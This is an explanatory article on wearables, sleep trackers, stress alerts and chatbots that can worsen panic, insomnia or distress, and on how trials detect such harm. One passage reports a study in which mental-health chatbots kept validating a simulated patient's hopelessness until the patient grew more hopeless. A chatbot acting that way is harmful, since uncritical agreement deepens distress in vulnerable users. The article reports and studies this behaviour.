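# AI interventions that worsen the condition they are meant to relieve

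## What it means for a helping tool to make things worse

People use a growing range of software, such as watches that warn of an unusual heartbeat, apps that score a night's sleep, and chatbots, to relieve stress, poor sleep, distraction, distress and loneliness. These tools help some users but make the problem worse for others. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Portocarrero Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a healthy 27-year-old man who felt a stabbing pain in his chest after a sports competition and feared a heart attack. He took repeated electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with his smartwatch, which classed them all as normal. He searched online, mistook an ordinary feature of the curve for a sign of a heart attack, and reached the emergency department that night in a panic.

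An iatrogenic effect is harm caused by a treatment or aid itself, not by the condition running its course. The target condition is the problem the tool exists to relieve, such as panic, insomnia or loneliness. *The recording of adverse events from psychological treatments in clinical trials* (Duggan, Parry and colleagues, 2014) defines harm as "a sustained deterioration that is caused directly by the psychological intervention". The deterioration has to last because some passing discomfort is often part of psychological change. Deterioration here means a worsening on the target condition's own measure, such as an insomnia questionnaire, by more than measurement error would explain. Researchers usually set that threshold with a statistic called the reliable change index.

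### Five outcomes that look alike

Suppose a person with insomnia uses a sleep-tracking app for three months and feels worse at the end. At least five different things could have happened.

- The app worsened the target condition. The user came to dread the morning score, lay awake over it, and now sleeps less than before.
- The app caused some other side effect. Sleep is no worse, but the user has given up evenings with friends to protect it. A sleep questionnaire would miss this.
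- The app did nothing. Sleep is where it would have been anyway, and the bad feeling is disappointment.
- The app displaced something better. The user put off a treatment that would have worked. Economists call such a loss an opportunity cost.
- The app takes the blame for a worsening that was coming anyway. People often reach for a sleep app when their sleep has begun to slide, and for some of them it goes on sliding.

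Whether a harm counts as a side effect or a worsening of the target condition can depend on what the tool was for. The Swiss patient bought his watch to check for irregular heart rhythms, after news coverage of a footballer's cardiac arrest. His heart was fine, so his panic was a side effect. If someone had bought the same watch to ease an ongoing fear about their heart, the same panic would be a worsening of the target condition. A developer has to write down the target condition before anyone can say whether the tool backfired.

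It is easy to wrongly blame a tool that users chose for themselves. Patients with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, worried more about their symptoms and treatment if they used a wearable device, according to UNC School of Medicine's *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety*. The devices may have caused the worry, but nobody assigned them at random, and a worried patient has more reason to buy one.

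Opportunity cost is harder to see, because nothing visibly goes wrong. The American school programme DARE, in which police officers teach pupils about the dangers of drugs, seems to be an example. Psychologists who re-analysed its trials wrote in Scientific American's *Some Psychological Interventions Are More Harmful Than Helpful* that it has little effect, and that the millions spent on it could have gone to programmes that benefit students. Duggan and colleagues go further and count it as harm when a patient gets an ineffective treatment although a better one was available. A trial can detect this harm only if it compares the tool with the better alternative rather than with no treatment.

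### What a comparison group adds

*Doing no harm in mindfulness-based programs* summarises research showing that between 3% and 10% of psychotherapy clients get worse with treatment. This figure includes both people whom therapy harmed and people who would have got worse without it, so it is not a rate of harm. In a single case, there is probably no way to tell which happened. Duggan and colleagues point out that when a depressed patient dies by suicide during treatment, it would be wrong to assume that the treatment was responsible.

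For a group, a control arm makes the separation possible. Researchers assign people at random either to use the tool or to go without it, and the people who go without show what would have happened anyway. Say that 7 of every 100 users deteriorate. If 7 of every 100 non-users do too, the tool caused no net worsening. If only 3 of every 100 non-users do, the tool caused about 4 of the 7 cases. Dividing 1 by that difference in rates gives the number needed to harm, which is how many people must use the tool for one more person to come to harm than in the comparison group:

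1 / (0.07 − 0.03) = 1 / 0.04 = 25

For a product with a million users, a number needed to harm of 25 means 40,000 extra cases.

The difference in that example is a net figure, so it can hide harm to some people that is offset by benefit to others. If each group had 7 cases, the tool could still have caused three people to deteriorate and prevented three others from deteriorating. The difference could also be partly due to chance. In a trial with 100 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval around the difference of 4 runs from about 2 fewer cases per 100 to 10 more, so the tool might even be mildly protective. With 1,000 people per arm and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between 2 and 6 extra cases per 100, and the number needed to harm is between 17 and 48.

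Counting the people who deteriorate while using a tool can badly mislead without a comparison group. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* (Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues, 2018) pooled the individual records of 3,805 people from 13 trials of online self-help for depression. Of those who got the programme, 5.8% deteriorated. Someone with only that figure might have reported that the programme harmed one user in seventeen. But 9.1% of the control groups deteriorated, so the programmes seem to have prevented about one deterioration for every 30 users. Some doubt remains because more people dropped out of the programmes than out of the control groups (28% against 22%), and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores.

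Other studies also found lower rates of deterioration with treatment than in control groups. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, which covers 38 studies of psychotherapy, reports a deterioration rate of 6% in therapy and 13% in the control groups. *Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program*, a trial of online and mobile gratitude exercises, found that depression reliably worsened in 13 of 100 users and 22 of 98 people on a waiting list, although the confidence interval extends to no difference.

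A control arm can also reveal harm that would otherwise be mistaken for the ordinary course of an illness. In 2012 a British trial was testing education and problem-solving sessions for adults with personality disorder when its monitoring committee noticed more overdoses, self-harm and suicide attempts among people who received the sessions than among those who did not. The steering committee could not rule out that the sessions had caused the harm, so it stopped recruitment. Duggan and colleagues knew of no earlier British trial of a psychological therapy that had stopped recruiting for that reason.

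### Debriefing, and what an average can hide

The best-known precedent is psychological debriefing. In the late twentieth century, services began offering it to people soon after accidents and disasters. In a single session, the person described the event in detail, talked about the feelings it caused, and was told that such reactions are normal. The session was meant to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a lasting condition of intrusive memories and avoidance.

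Cochrane's *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, a systematic review of 15 trials, found no evidence that it did. The review gives its results as effect sizes, which allow a comparison between trials that used different questionnaires. An effect size of this kind is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average:

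effect size = (average of treated group − average of control arm) / standard deviation

If scores on a PTSD scale have a standard deviation of 10 points and the debriefed group averages 2.6 points higher than the control group, the effect size is 0.26. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Debriefed people averaged more severe symptoms at every follow-up, with effect sizes of 0.11 at one to four months, 0.26 at six to thirteen months and 0.17 at three years. An effect size of 0.26 means the average debriefed person had more severe symptoms than about 60% of the control group. Its confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.50, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large as the estimate. The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing should cease.

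Small averages like these, and even good ones, can conceal a larger harm to a few people. For example, a trial might compare 100 users of a relaxation app with non-users whose anxiety does not change. If 80 users improve by 5 points on an anxiety scale and 20 get worse by 5, the average improvement is (80 × 5 − 20 × 5) / 100 = 3 points. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, that is an effect size of 0.3. A buyer would see a modestly effective product, even though one user in five got worse. Such a split is plausible. Duggan and colleagues note that relaxation helps some people who have panic attacks but can set off an attack in others, because it draws attention to sensations inside the body.

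Something similar may have happened with debriefing. *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) followed up patients three years after a one-hour session in an Oxford hospital. Overall, patients who had been debriefed and those who had not did not differ significantly on a scale of intrusive memories and avoidance. Debriefing made no difference to people whose early symptoms were milder. Among those with severe early symptoms, roughly the top quarter, the patients without debriefing recovered, while the debriefed patients were still ill. The result is important but rests on few patients. Only 61 of the original 106 took part in the follow-up, and about 17 of them had high early scores. Within this smaller group, the debriefed patients had worse injuries, and adjusting for the injuries weakened the finding without removing it.

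The other trial with a long follow-up also needs careful interpretation. Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues (1997), in *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma*, found PTSD at 13 months in 26% of debriefed patients and 9% of controls. At face value, that is a number needed to harm of about six. But by chance, the debriefed group had more severe burns and higher initial distress, which both predict a worse outcome, so the true harm is probably smaller.

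Nobody has established why debriefing would do damage. Mayou and colleagues speculate that very early exposure to the memory disturbs normal recovery, or that the session led patients to brood on the accident. A 2026 review, *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, takes a similar view. It says that most people who live through a trauma never develop PTSD, and that going over the event again may interfere with a recovery already under way. Harm may also take time to show. *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress* notes that, in one review of 11 debriefing trials, the studies with the longest follow-up were the most likely to find negative effects.

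The evidence is mixed. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a 2023 meta-analysis of debriefing after trauma at work, includes four controlled studies with a significant benefit and one with a significant harm, and finds no consistent benefit overall. It excludes studies without a control group, which had reported especially large improvements that natural recovery could explain. Without a comparison group, researchers can mistake a useless treatment for an effective one, or an effective treatment for a harmful one.

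The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld (2007) included debriefing in a list of potentially harmful therapies that also included "Scared Straight" programmes (in which prison inmates try to frighten young offenders out of crime), boot camps for badly behaved adolescents, grief counselling and DARE. Claims of harm need testing as much as claims of benefit do, and a later re-analysis, described in the University of Kansas' *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'* (2021), covered more than 70 studies and over 560 statistical results. The evidence of harm held up for group debriefing and Scared Straight. Harm looked unlikely for DARE and for grief counselling, which may well help. There was too little data to judge boot camps.

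Asking users whether they liked the help cannot replace such a test. In the Cambridge-Somerville trial, which Duggan and colleagues retell, delinquent boys received five years of supportive counselling. Thirty years later, 59% of matched pairs showed no difference between the counselled and uncounselled member. In the remaining 41%, the counselled member had done worse, on measures that included early death, alcoholism and reoffending. The boys and their parents had said they appreciated the counsellors.

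### The maintaining loop

A number needed to harm measures the size of a problem but doesn't identify its cause. To find the cause, it helps to look at the maintaining loop, the cycle that keeps a condition going. A symptom appears, the person interprets it as a sign of something bad, and their response brings on more of the symptom.

The Swiss patient's evening fits this description closely. He felt a pain that came with movement, almost certainly muscular, and interpreted it as a possible heart attack. He responded by repeatedly recording his heart and reading about what the curves might mean. The fear that followed gave him palpitations, sweating and difficulty breathing, so he had more symptoms to explain. The watch raised no alarm, and it displays a notice that it cannot detect heart attacks, but it made checking effortless. To curb repeated checking, Zenzes and colleagues suggest that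 the watch could start an exercise to relax and distract the wearer once the number of recordings in an hour passes some limit.

Any tool can be assessed by which step of this loop its output strengthens, and the answer can differ between users of the same product. In interviews for *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, patients tended to feel safe when the automatic reading was normal and anxious when it was abnormal. The Swiss patient, however, panicked despite having only normal readings.

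A chatbot can sustain the loop even when all its replies look kind. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) had a language model play patients in conversation with three open-source mental health chatbots. The chatbots gave suitable crisis information 85% to 92% of the time when a test message mentioned suicide directly, but they did less well in longer conversations. In the pattern the researchers found most striking, the simulated patient voiced hopelessness, the chatbot answered that the feeling was understandable, and the patient confided something darker. By the twelfth to fifteenth turn, the patient was more hopeless than at the start. The chatbot's replies strengthened the patient's interpretation because they never offered another way to see things. Because the patients were simulated, the experiment shows how this harm can happen but does not estimate how many real users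 it affects.

Therapists can notice that a client is getting worse and change course. Most self-guided programmes, as Karyotaki and colleagues point out, do not respond to deterioration at all, so it is more important to look for the loop in advance. Alerts interrupt users to warn them of things like a fast pulse or rising stress, and may make a harmless sensation seem frightening. Feedback tools show a score or a chart, which turns a vague impression of a bad night into a definite judgement. Coaching tools may recommend actions that prolong the problem. Chatbots talk with people in distress and can end up agreeing with the thoughts behind it. Companions offer lonely people a continuing relationship with an AI character, which may ease an evening alone but also make it easier to spend the next one alone.

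## Deciding when an alert about stress or panic does more harm than good

For someone prone to panic, an alert about a fast pulse or rising stress can set off the attack it is meant to prevent. Whether the alert is worth sending depends on how often it is wrong and how people react to it. Researchers have not measured either very well for the people most at risk.

### The panic loop

A panic attack is an abrupt surge of fear that peaks within minutes and brings symptoms such as a pounding heart, sweating, breathlessness and dizziness. People with panic disorder have such attacks repeatedly and live in fear of the next one. A common account of what happens in an attack is a fast version of the maintaining loop:

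1. A bodily sensation appears. Someone climbs a flight of stairs, for instance, and their heart beats harder.
2. The person reads the sensation as danger, perhaps as the start of a heart attack.
3. Fear rises.
4. Fear makes the heart beat faster still, and may add sweating and breathlessness.
5. The stronger sensation looks like proof of the danger, which takes the person back to step 2 with more to be afraid of.

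A wrist alert can contribute to this loop at step 1 by drawing attention to a heartbeat that the wearer would have ignored. It can also contribute at step 2 by telling the wearer that they are stressed, instead of reporting a pulse of 110 and leaving them to interpret it.

### Experiments with false heart-rate feedback

If the loop works this way, people should become frightened just from believing that their heart has sped up. Ehlers and colleagues (1988), in *Anxiety induced by false heart rate feedback in patients with panic disorder*, tested this on 25 patients who had panic attacks and 25 matched controls who did not. Participants first received accurate feedback on their heart rate, which did not change their anxiety. The researchers then gave them false feedback showing an abrupt rise, which made the patients more anxious and physically aroused. Patients and controls were equally accurate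 at sensing their own heart rate, so the patients' fear seems to have come from how they interpreted the feedback rather than from sharper perception.

The comparison covers only the 19 patients and 16 controls who believed the false feedback, and leaves out the six patients and nine controls who did not. This makes sense, since a reading that someone takes for a fault is unlikely to frighten them, but it limits the result to people who trust their device. It also weakens the matching, because the believers in the two groups may have resembled each other less than the full groups did.

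In one published case, a patient with panic disorder who did not avoid any situations out of fear had an unmistakable panic attack in response to false feedback that their heart rate had suddenly risen. This shows that false feedback can trigger a panic attack, but we can't tell from a single case how often it does.

*Responses to false physiological feedback in individuals with panic attacks* (Story and Craske, 2008) compared a low-anxiety group with people who had a history of panic attacks and high anxiety sensitivity, a tendency to fear the sensations of anxiety. Accurate feedback again had little effect. False feedback affected both groups, and their heart rates responded about equally, but the high-risk group reported more symptoms specific to panic. A false alert may therefore unsettle almost anyone, but it seems more likely to start the panic loop in people who already have attacks,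 who are also the most natural users of a panic alert.

These experiments don't show that accurate alerts are harmless, because the accurate feedback presumably showed an ordinary pulse. A real alert goes out when the pulse is high, and an accurate report of a racing heart might frighten a panic-prone wearer as much as a false one.

### Alerts about the heart

The best-known evidence from everyday use comes from *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (Rosman and colleagues, 2024), which studied 172 patients with atrial fibrillation. Their average age was 73, and 83 of them used a wearable. As already described, the wearable users worried more about their symptoms and treatment. One in five users felt anxious when the device notified them of an irregular rhythm, and one in five always contacted their doctor. The paper's abstract combines the two figures, as if the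 same people did both. UNC Health, whose patients took part, reports them separately and describes the reaction as intense fear and anxiety.

Over nine months, users also had more heart tests and more ablations, procedures that destroy small areas of heart tissue to stop faulty signals. To make the comparison fairer, Rosman and colleagues matched users with non-users on a propensity score, an estimate of how likely a person with given characteristics is to own a wearable. This matching can balance only the characteristics they recorded. A patient whose fibrillation is getting worse has reason both to buy a watch and to have an ablation. If the records don't capture the worsening, the watch will seem to have led to the ablation. The researchers themselves call for randomised studies.

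Anxiety after a notification is harder to attribute to other causes, because it is a reaction to the alert itself. But it can't be compared with anxiety in non-users, who receive no alerts. Some patients can feel an episode of fibrillation and may be just as frightened when they notice one without a watch. Some of the fear may also be useful, because atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke and a correct alert can lead to treatment that lowers it. UNC Health notes that it is unclear whether the patients who contacted their doctors needed to.

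Other studies of heart monitoring found less anxiety, although they are weaker evidence than they first appear. Otabil, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients*, studied 96 stroke survivors who received a smartwatch to check for atrial fibrillation. Anxiety changed by about the same amount in the 24 who had owned a smartwatch before and the 72 who had not. But everyone in this analysis wore the study watch, so the result would have looked the same if the watch had made both groups equally anxious.

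A related analysis by Filippaios and colleagues, which Otabil and colleagues summarise, compared participants who received alerts about atrial fibrillation with participants who did not. The alerts seemed unlikely to cause significant anxiety in older people, but may have led them to rate their own health as worse. The alerts were triggered by heart rhythm, not assigned at random, so the people who received them may have been less healthy to begin with.

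*Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring* reports Dutch interviews with 18 patients. None felt distressed by a watch that screened for irregular rhythms in the background, but the screening never produced a notification during the week they wore it. Two patients did get a result of possible arrhythmia from recordings they took themselves. One phoned an out-of-hours doctor, and the other felt anxious but waited, as the researchers had advised. Some patients also felt insecure when the software could not read their recordings.

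### Alerts about stress

A cardiologist can check an irregular-rhythm alert against an ECG tracing, but stress has no equivalent, so the obvious way to check a stress alert is to ask the wearer. Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* describes how Björn Siepe, Eiko Fried and their team collected smartwatch data from nearly 800 people for three months and asked them four times a day about their thoughts, feelings and activities. The watch data barely matched people's answers, especially on stress. When a watch registered stress, its wearer rarely reported feeling any. Fried's explanation is that watches infer stress mostly from heart rate and its variability, and the heart also speeds up with excitement or sexual arousal.

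If the watches are meant to relieve felt stress, then an alert sent to someone who feels fine is a false alert, even if the pulse reading is accurate. This holds even when the watch picks up bodily strain that the person has failed to notice, as it may sometimes do.

Such errors matter more if wearers believe them, and *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis et al., 2018) suggests that they may. In a survey of 188 people, many expected automatic stress and emotion trackers to measure their feelings objectively. The researchers then showed 64 participants a reading of their own skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The system presented the signal to some as a measure of being "alert and engaged" and to others as a measure of being "stressed", and gave the rest no label. The labels significantly changed how participants judged their own emotions. Participants deferred to the system even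 though they had ways of testing it, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed it had privileged information about how they felt.

Together, the two studies suggest that a stress alert can often be wrong about how a person feels and that the person may then come to agree with it. If so, the alert carries out step 2 of the panic loop. Neither study measured panic, though, and the labelling experiment does not show that the effect lasts. The positive label also influenced people, which designers could use when they redesign an alert. The next section covers sham sleep scores, which raise the same problem of deference.

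### Where feedback seems to help

Some people do not recognise their anxiety soon enough to do anything about it. In *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology*, Nguyen, Cardy and colleagues (2021) tested the Anxiety Meter, a device for autistic children and teenagers who may have this difficulty. It uses heart-rate sensors to move a bar on a tablet from green through yellow to red, and it makes a sound and vibrates once the bar reaches yellow. Over three visits, staff taught the participants to use the device and to calm themselves with deep breathing. On the fourth visit, the participants had to prepare a speech for three strangers. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the live bar or a bar that never moved.

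All 14 participants with live feedback began deep breathing, compared with 4 of 12 in the control arm, and 11 of the 14 said the breathing made them calmer. This is a large difference for a small pilot trial, but the main outcome was whether participants started the exercise, not how anxious they were. The groups did not differ significantly on the physiological measures. The control arm's motionless bar also stayed in the green zone throughout. Although participants knew which group they were in, this display of calm may have discouraged some of the control arm from doing the exercise, which would exaggerate the benefit of live feedback.

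The trial's main limitation as evidence about alerts is that false ones were very unlikely. Every participant faced a stressful task, and the researchers had already excluded children whose heart rate barely rose under stress or who had not mastered the breathing. Someone who turns on a watch's stress alerts may get many false ones and may not have practised how to respond to any of them.

In *Mindfulness-based stress reduction training supplemented with physiological signals from smartwatch improves mindfulness*, Sumińska and Rynkiewicz (2025) came closer to everyday use. They offered stressed but otherwise healthy adults an eight-week mindfulness course, either alone or with a smartwatch that notified them when their stress level was high. They asked the watch group to treat each notification as a cue to pause and observe their experience. A third group took no course. Of 72 participants,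 63 finished. Stress fell in both course groups, but mindfulness rose significantly only in the group with watches, while anxiety fell significantly only in the group that took the course without them.

Sumińska and Rynkiewicz take this to mean that the watch limited the benefits of the course, but their figures only weakly support that. On the main anxiety questionnaire, the average fell by almost the same amount with the watch (3.2 points) as without it (3.4 points). Only one of these falls reached statistical significance, and only just (p = 0.049), but that isn't evidence that the two differ. The gap was wider on a second questionnaire, with falls of 0.15 points with the watch and 0.44 without it, although the watch group had started less anxious and had less room to improve. The trial doesn't show that stress alerts raise anxiety. It also doesn't show that they are safe for people prone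 to panic, because it excluded people with anxiety disorders.

In a more recent study, *Integration of Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention With Wearable-Based Digital Phenotypes* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2026), young Korean adults used an anxiety app and a smartwatch for eight weeks. Among the 29 who finished, the average score on a 21-point anxiety questionnaire fell by 4.8 points. The study had no control arm, so some of this improvement may have been natural recovery, and it excluded people with severe anxiety. It also didn't test alerts in the sense used here, because participants chose when the app would ask about their feelings and a change in heart rate never triggered an interruption.

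These results are compatible with the experiments on false feedback, because the two sets of studies involved different people in different circumstances. Feedback looks most promising for people who have learned how to respond to it and who do not already fear their own heartbeat. Nobody seems to have run the trial that matters most here, in which people who have panic attacks go about their lives with alerts either on or off.

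### Counting the false alerts

Without such a trial, a hypothetical calculation can show what an alert would have to achieve. Suppose an app predicts each morning whether its user will have a panic attack that day, and attacks would occur on 50 of 1,000 days. The app sends an alert on 80% of attack days (its sensitivity) and sends none on 80% of the other days (its specificity).

true alerts = 0.80 × 50 = 40

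false alerts = 0.20 × 950 = 190

A developer could truthfully advertise this app as 80% accurate, yet only 40 of its 230 alerts, or 17%, would be right. So few days include an attack that even a modest error rate on the other days produces far more false alerts than true ones.

Now suppose that a true alert gives the user time to do something useful, and that this prevents half of the attacks it precedes. That makes 20 attacks prevented. The alerts break even if the false ones provoke 20 new attacks:

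break-even share = 20 / 190 = 10.5%

If more than about one false alert in ten provokes an attack, the user has more attacks with the app than without it. The same sum works for any alert:

break-even share = (share of attacks prevented × true alerts) / false alerts

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions, as these variations show.

| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Attacks prevented | Break-even share |
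|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 190 | 20 | 10.5% |
| A true alert prevents one attack in ten, not half | 40 | 190 | 4 | 2.1% |
| Attacks on 14 days in 1,000, not 50 | 11 | 197 | 6 | 2.8% |
| Specificity of 95% | 40 | 48 | 20 | 42% |
| Alerts on a random 20% of days | 10 | 190 | 5 | 2.6% |

Fifty attack days in 1,000 is a reasonable figure for people who have panic attacks. In *Exploration of wearable sensor measures associated with panic attacks*, Kairamkonda, McGinnis and colleagues (2026) followed American students who wore a sensor ring and had at least one attack during the academic year. They report attacks on 4.8% of days for students without a diagnosis, 5.6% for those with panic disorder and 5.8% for those with depression. They also counted 148 attacks in 10,643 days of data, or 1.4%. That rate is probably too low, because the students received the daily question about panic on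 only a third of the study days. The third row of the table uses the 1.4% rate as a pessimistic case.

Nobody has measured how often a false alert provokes a panic attack. One in five of Rosman's patients felt anxious after a notification, but anxiety is much less severe than a panic attack, and those patients were mostly elderly people with a heart condition. The laboratory experiments show that patients react to a falsely reported rise in heart rate, but they don't give a rate of full attacks. That rate may well fall over time as users learn that most alerts are false, but users would then have reason to ignore the true alerts too.

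The share of attacks that a true alert prevents is just as uncertain, and the second row shows how much the result depends on it. An accurate alert does little for someone who has no way to prevent the attack. The calculation also leaves out some harms. A false alert that provokes no attack may still spoil a morning or lead someone to stay at home. The ten attacks that arrive without an alert may be more frightening for a user who has come to expect a warning.

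Such an app's own records can also mislead anyone who uses them to judge whether it helps. At the break-even point, 20 of the 40 true alerts prevent an attack and 20 of the 190 false alerts provoke one. The log then shows 40 of the 230 alerts followed by an attack, the same as if the alerts had no effect on anyone. If false alerts provoked attacks twice as often, 60 of the 230 alerts would be followed by an attack. The predictor would seem to have improved from 17% to 26% correct, even though the alerts were causing more attacks than they prevented. To detect this, a developer needs a control group whose app makes the same predictions but keeps them hidden.

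### What the published predictors can do

The published predictors do not show that anyone can reach the example's 80% for panic attacks on a given day. In an influential early attempt, *Panic Attack Prediction Using Wearable Devices and Machine Learning*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2022) followed 59 Taiwanese patients with panic disorder and combined smartwatch data with questionnaires and air-quality readings. Their seven-day predictions were 67% to 81% accurate, depending on the algorithm. A rule that always predicted no attack would have been right for 65% of their training data.

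The data labelling also makes the task easier than real forecasting. Every two weeks, patients reported whether they had had an attack in the past week, and the researchers applied the answer to all seven days. A day could therefore be labelled as preceding an attack that had already happened. The model may partly have detected bad weeks already under way instead of predicting them, particularly as anxiety and depression questionnaires were among its most important inputs.

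*Panic Attack Prediction for Patients With Panic Disorder via Machine Learning* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher accuracy of 99%, but that figure is not based on observed panic attacks. The researchers took about 45,000 recordings from a general hospital database of electrocardiograms, calculated how unusual each person's heart-rate variability was for their age, and trained a model to predict the result. The model's two most important inputs were heart-rate variability and age, so it had largely learned to reproduce the researchers' own formula. The abstract also gives an accuracy of 71%, which again refers to anomalies in heart-rate variability. A study with actual patients was still awaiting ethical approval when the paper came out.

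The most careful test also had the weakest results. *Development of personalized machine learning models for predicting panic attacks* (Kairamkonda, Cherian and colleagues, 2026) used ring data from 39 students to forecast whether each would have an attack in the coming week. It measured precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be right, averaged over the possible alert thresholds. It then divided this average by the share of weeks that contained an attack, so a score of 1 is no better than guessing. A single model for all students scored 0.99, while separate models for each student scored 1.17, with a confidence interval from 1.05 to 1.25. Around 45% of the test weeks contained an attack, so a score of 1.17 means an average precision of roughly 53%, compared with about 45% for guessing.

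Even this small gain was statistically significant for only one of the four algorithms the researchers tried. Models for eight of the students did much better, with a combined score of 2.26, but the researchers identified those eight by their test results, so luck may explain part of the improvement. A forecast based only on a student's recent attacks scored 1.14, and the researchers could not show that data from the ring improved it. They also did not choose an alert threshold, so the study gives no sensitivity or specificity to use in the calculation above. Weekly forecasts produce fewer false alerts than daily ones because a week is much more likely than a day to contain an attack, but the user has to live with each warning for a week.

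Neither of these recent teams tested its predictor with alerts switched on. Oh and colleagues used stored hospital recordings. Kairamkonda and colleagues analysed the ring data afterwards, and they warn that false alarms would tire users and might cause psychological harm. The closest thing to a test with live alerts is a Taiwanese programme described by Garmin, which made the watches for it. The programme added an app, remote contact with health professionals and the prediction model to patients' usual treatment for panic disorder. Participants reported feeling more in control of their symptoms, but the benefit could have come from the professionals, the app or the predictions. Garmin does not report how many false alerts there were or how many attacks followed them.

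This evidence gives little reason to send panic forecasts to people who have attacks, except in a trial. When a vendor quotes an accuracy figure, the buyer should ask what the model was predicting, how often its alerts would be false among the intended users, and whether people had fewer attacks with the alerts on than off.

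## Giving feedback on sleep and support for attention

As with a stress alert, people may trust a sleep score over their own impression. A low score can also lead them to try harder to sleep, and nobody can fall asleep by trying hard. Tools that support attention have a similar problem, since a reminder to concentrate is also an interruption.

### How trying to sleep keeps people awake

Insomnia is a lasting difficulty falling or staying asleep that also affects how a person functions during the day. In *Cognitive factors and processes in models of insomnia*, Tang, Saconi and colleagues (2023) compared nine theories of insomnia and found that worry is the factor the theories most often share. Two of the theories suggest how a tool meant to improve sleep could make it worse.

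The psychologist Colin Espie and colleagues argue that good sleepers drop off without giving it much thought, and that sleep becomes harder when a person pays attention to it, then sets out to make it happen, and finally puts effort into it, for example by going to bed earlier. Allison Harvey's theory describes a loop that keeps insomnia going. A person worries about not sleeping enough. The worry makes them tense and alert, and they start looking for signs of trouble, such as a racing mind at night or heavy eyes the next day. They usually find some and conclude that they are sleeping and coping worse than they are, which gives them more to worry about. They may also take precautions, such as napping or cancelling plans, and so never find out that they would have managed without them.

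A nightly score can feed this loop by giving the person another sign to look out for and a target to meet. A low score can also start the day's worry before they have noticed how they feel. In the editorial *Orthosomnia*, Pham (2026) describes users who respond to small dips in their numbers with stricter routines or more time in bed. If they cannot sleep during the extra time, they lie awake longer. Pham suggests that feeling obliged to act on the data may be more stressful than the measurement itself.

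There is better evidence that monitoring prolongs insomnia than that it causes it. *Sleep-Related Cognitive Processes and the Incidence of Insomnia Over Time* found that people who monitored themselves for signs of poor sleep were no more likely to develop insomnia later, after adjusting for other factors. In earlier work on the same population, people with insomnia who came to monitor less were more likely to recover. The researchers suggest that monitoring may matter more as insomnia goes on. They also note that monitoring overlapped with precautions like napping, so the effect of each is hard to separate. If they are right about the timing, a tracker is riskier for someone who already has insomnia than for someone who sleeps well.

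### Orthosomnia

In *Orthosomnia*, Baron, Abbott and colleagues (2017) coined the title word to describe an excessive preoccupation with perfect sleep, as measured by a tracker. They described three patients and noted that a growing number of people were seeking treatment because a tracker had shown light or restless sleep. These patients often felt that the tracker's data matched their experience better than validated sleep tests did.

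Orthosomnia is not an established disorder, and researchers don't agree on whether a device has to be involved. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* (Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues, 2025) describes a questionnaire built from items that sleep experts had judged relevant. Answers from 994 British adults fell into three groups: preoccupation with sleep that interferes with life, rigid sleep habits, and tracking with devices. Only two items clearly belonged to the tracking group, so the researchers dropped it. Tracking was also only modestly correlated with interference and rigidity (0.33 and 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match). Evidently, plenty of people who track their sleep aren't preoccupied by it, and some people are preoccupied with sleep even though they don't track it.

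*Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* (Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the first estimate of how common orthosomnia is, based on a survey of 523 adults. The researchers counted a person as having orthosomnia if they regularly used a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, did not have severe general anxiety, and scored above a cutoff on a questionnaire about anxiety and preoccupation with sleep. Scores on the questionnaire run from 10 to 50, and there is no agreed cutoff, so the researchers tried several.

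| Cutoff on the sleep-anxiety questionnaire | People counted | Share of all 523 | Share of the 187 tracker users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 16 | 3.0% | 9% |
| 35 or more | 45 | 8.6% | 24% |
| 30 or more | 73 | 14.0% | 39% |

The lowest cutoff is hard to defend because at least half of the participants who did not use a tracker also scored 30 or more. Of the 83 tracker users who had insomnia symptoms without severe anxiety, 73 scored that high, so the cutoff mostly identifies people who have insomnia and use a tracker. The definition does not require them to be worried about the tracker's numbers. The participants were also mostly young women (the median age was 21, and 81% were female), so none of the three figures can be applied to the general population.

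The study cannot show that trackers cause the preoccupation. Tracker users scored higher on the sleep-anxiety questionnaire, with a median of 35 against 30 for everyone else. But the researchers surveyed everyone only once, so the anxiety may have come first, as with the heart patients who wore devices. Comparing rates of the preoccupation between the two groups isn't meaningful either, because its definition includes tracker use and the rate among people without trackers is therefore zero.

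Users report milder effects when asked directly. *Sleep in the age of technology* (Berge, Lundekvam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,002 Norwegian adults, 461 of whom had used a sleep app. About one in six of these users agreed that the app had made them more worried about their sleep, while 13% agreed that it had improved their sleep and fewer than 3% that it had made it worse. Among users aged 18 to 35, 23.5% reported more worry, compared with about 5% of those over 65.

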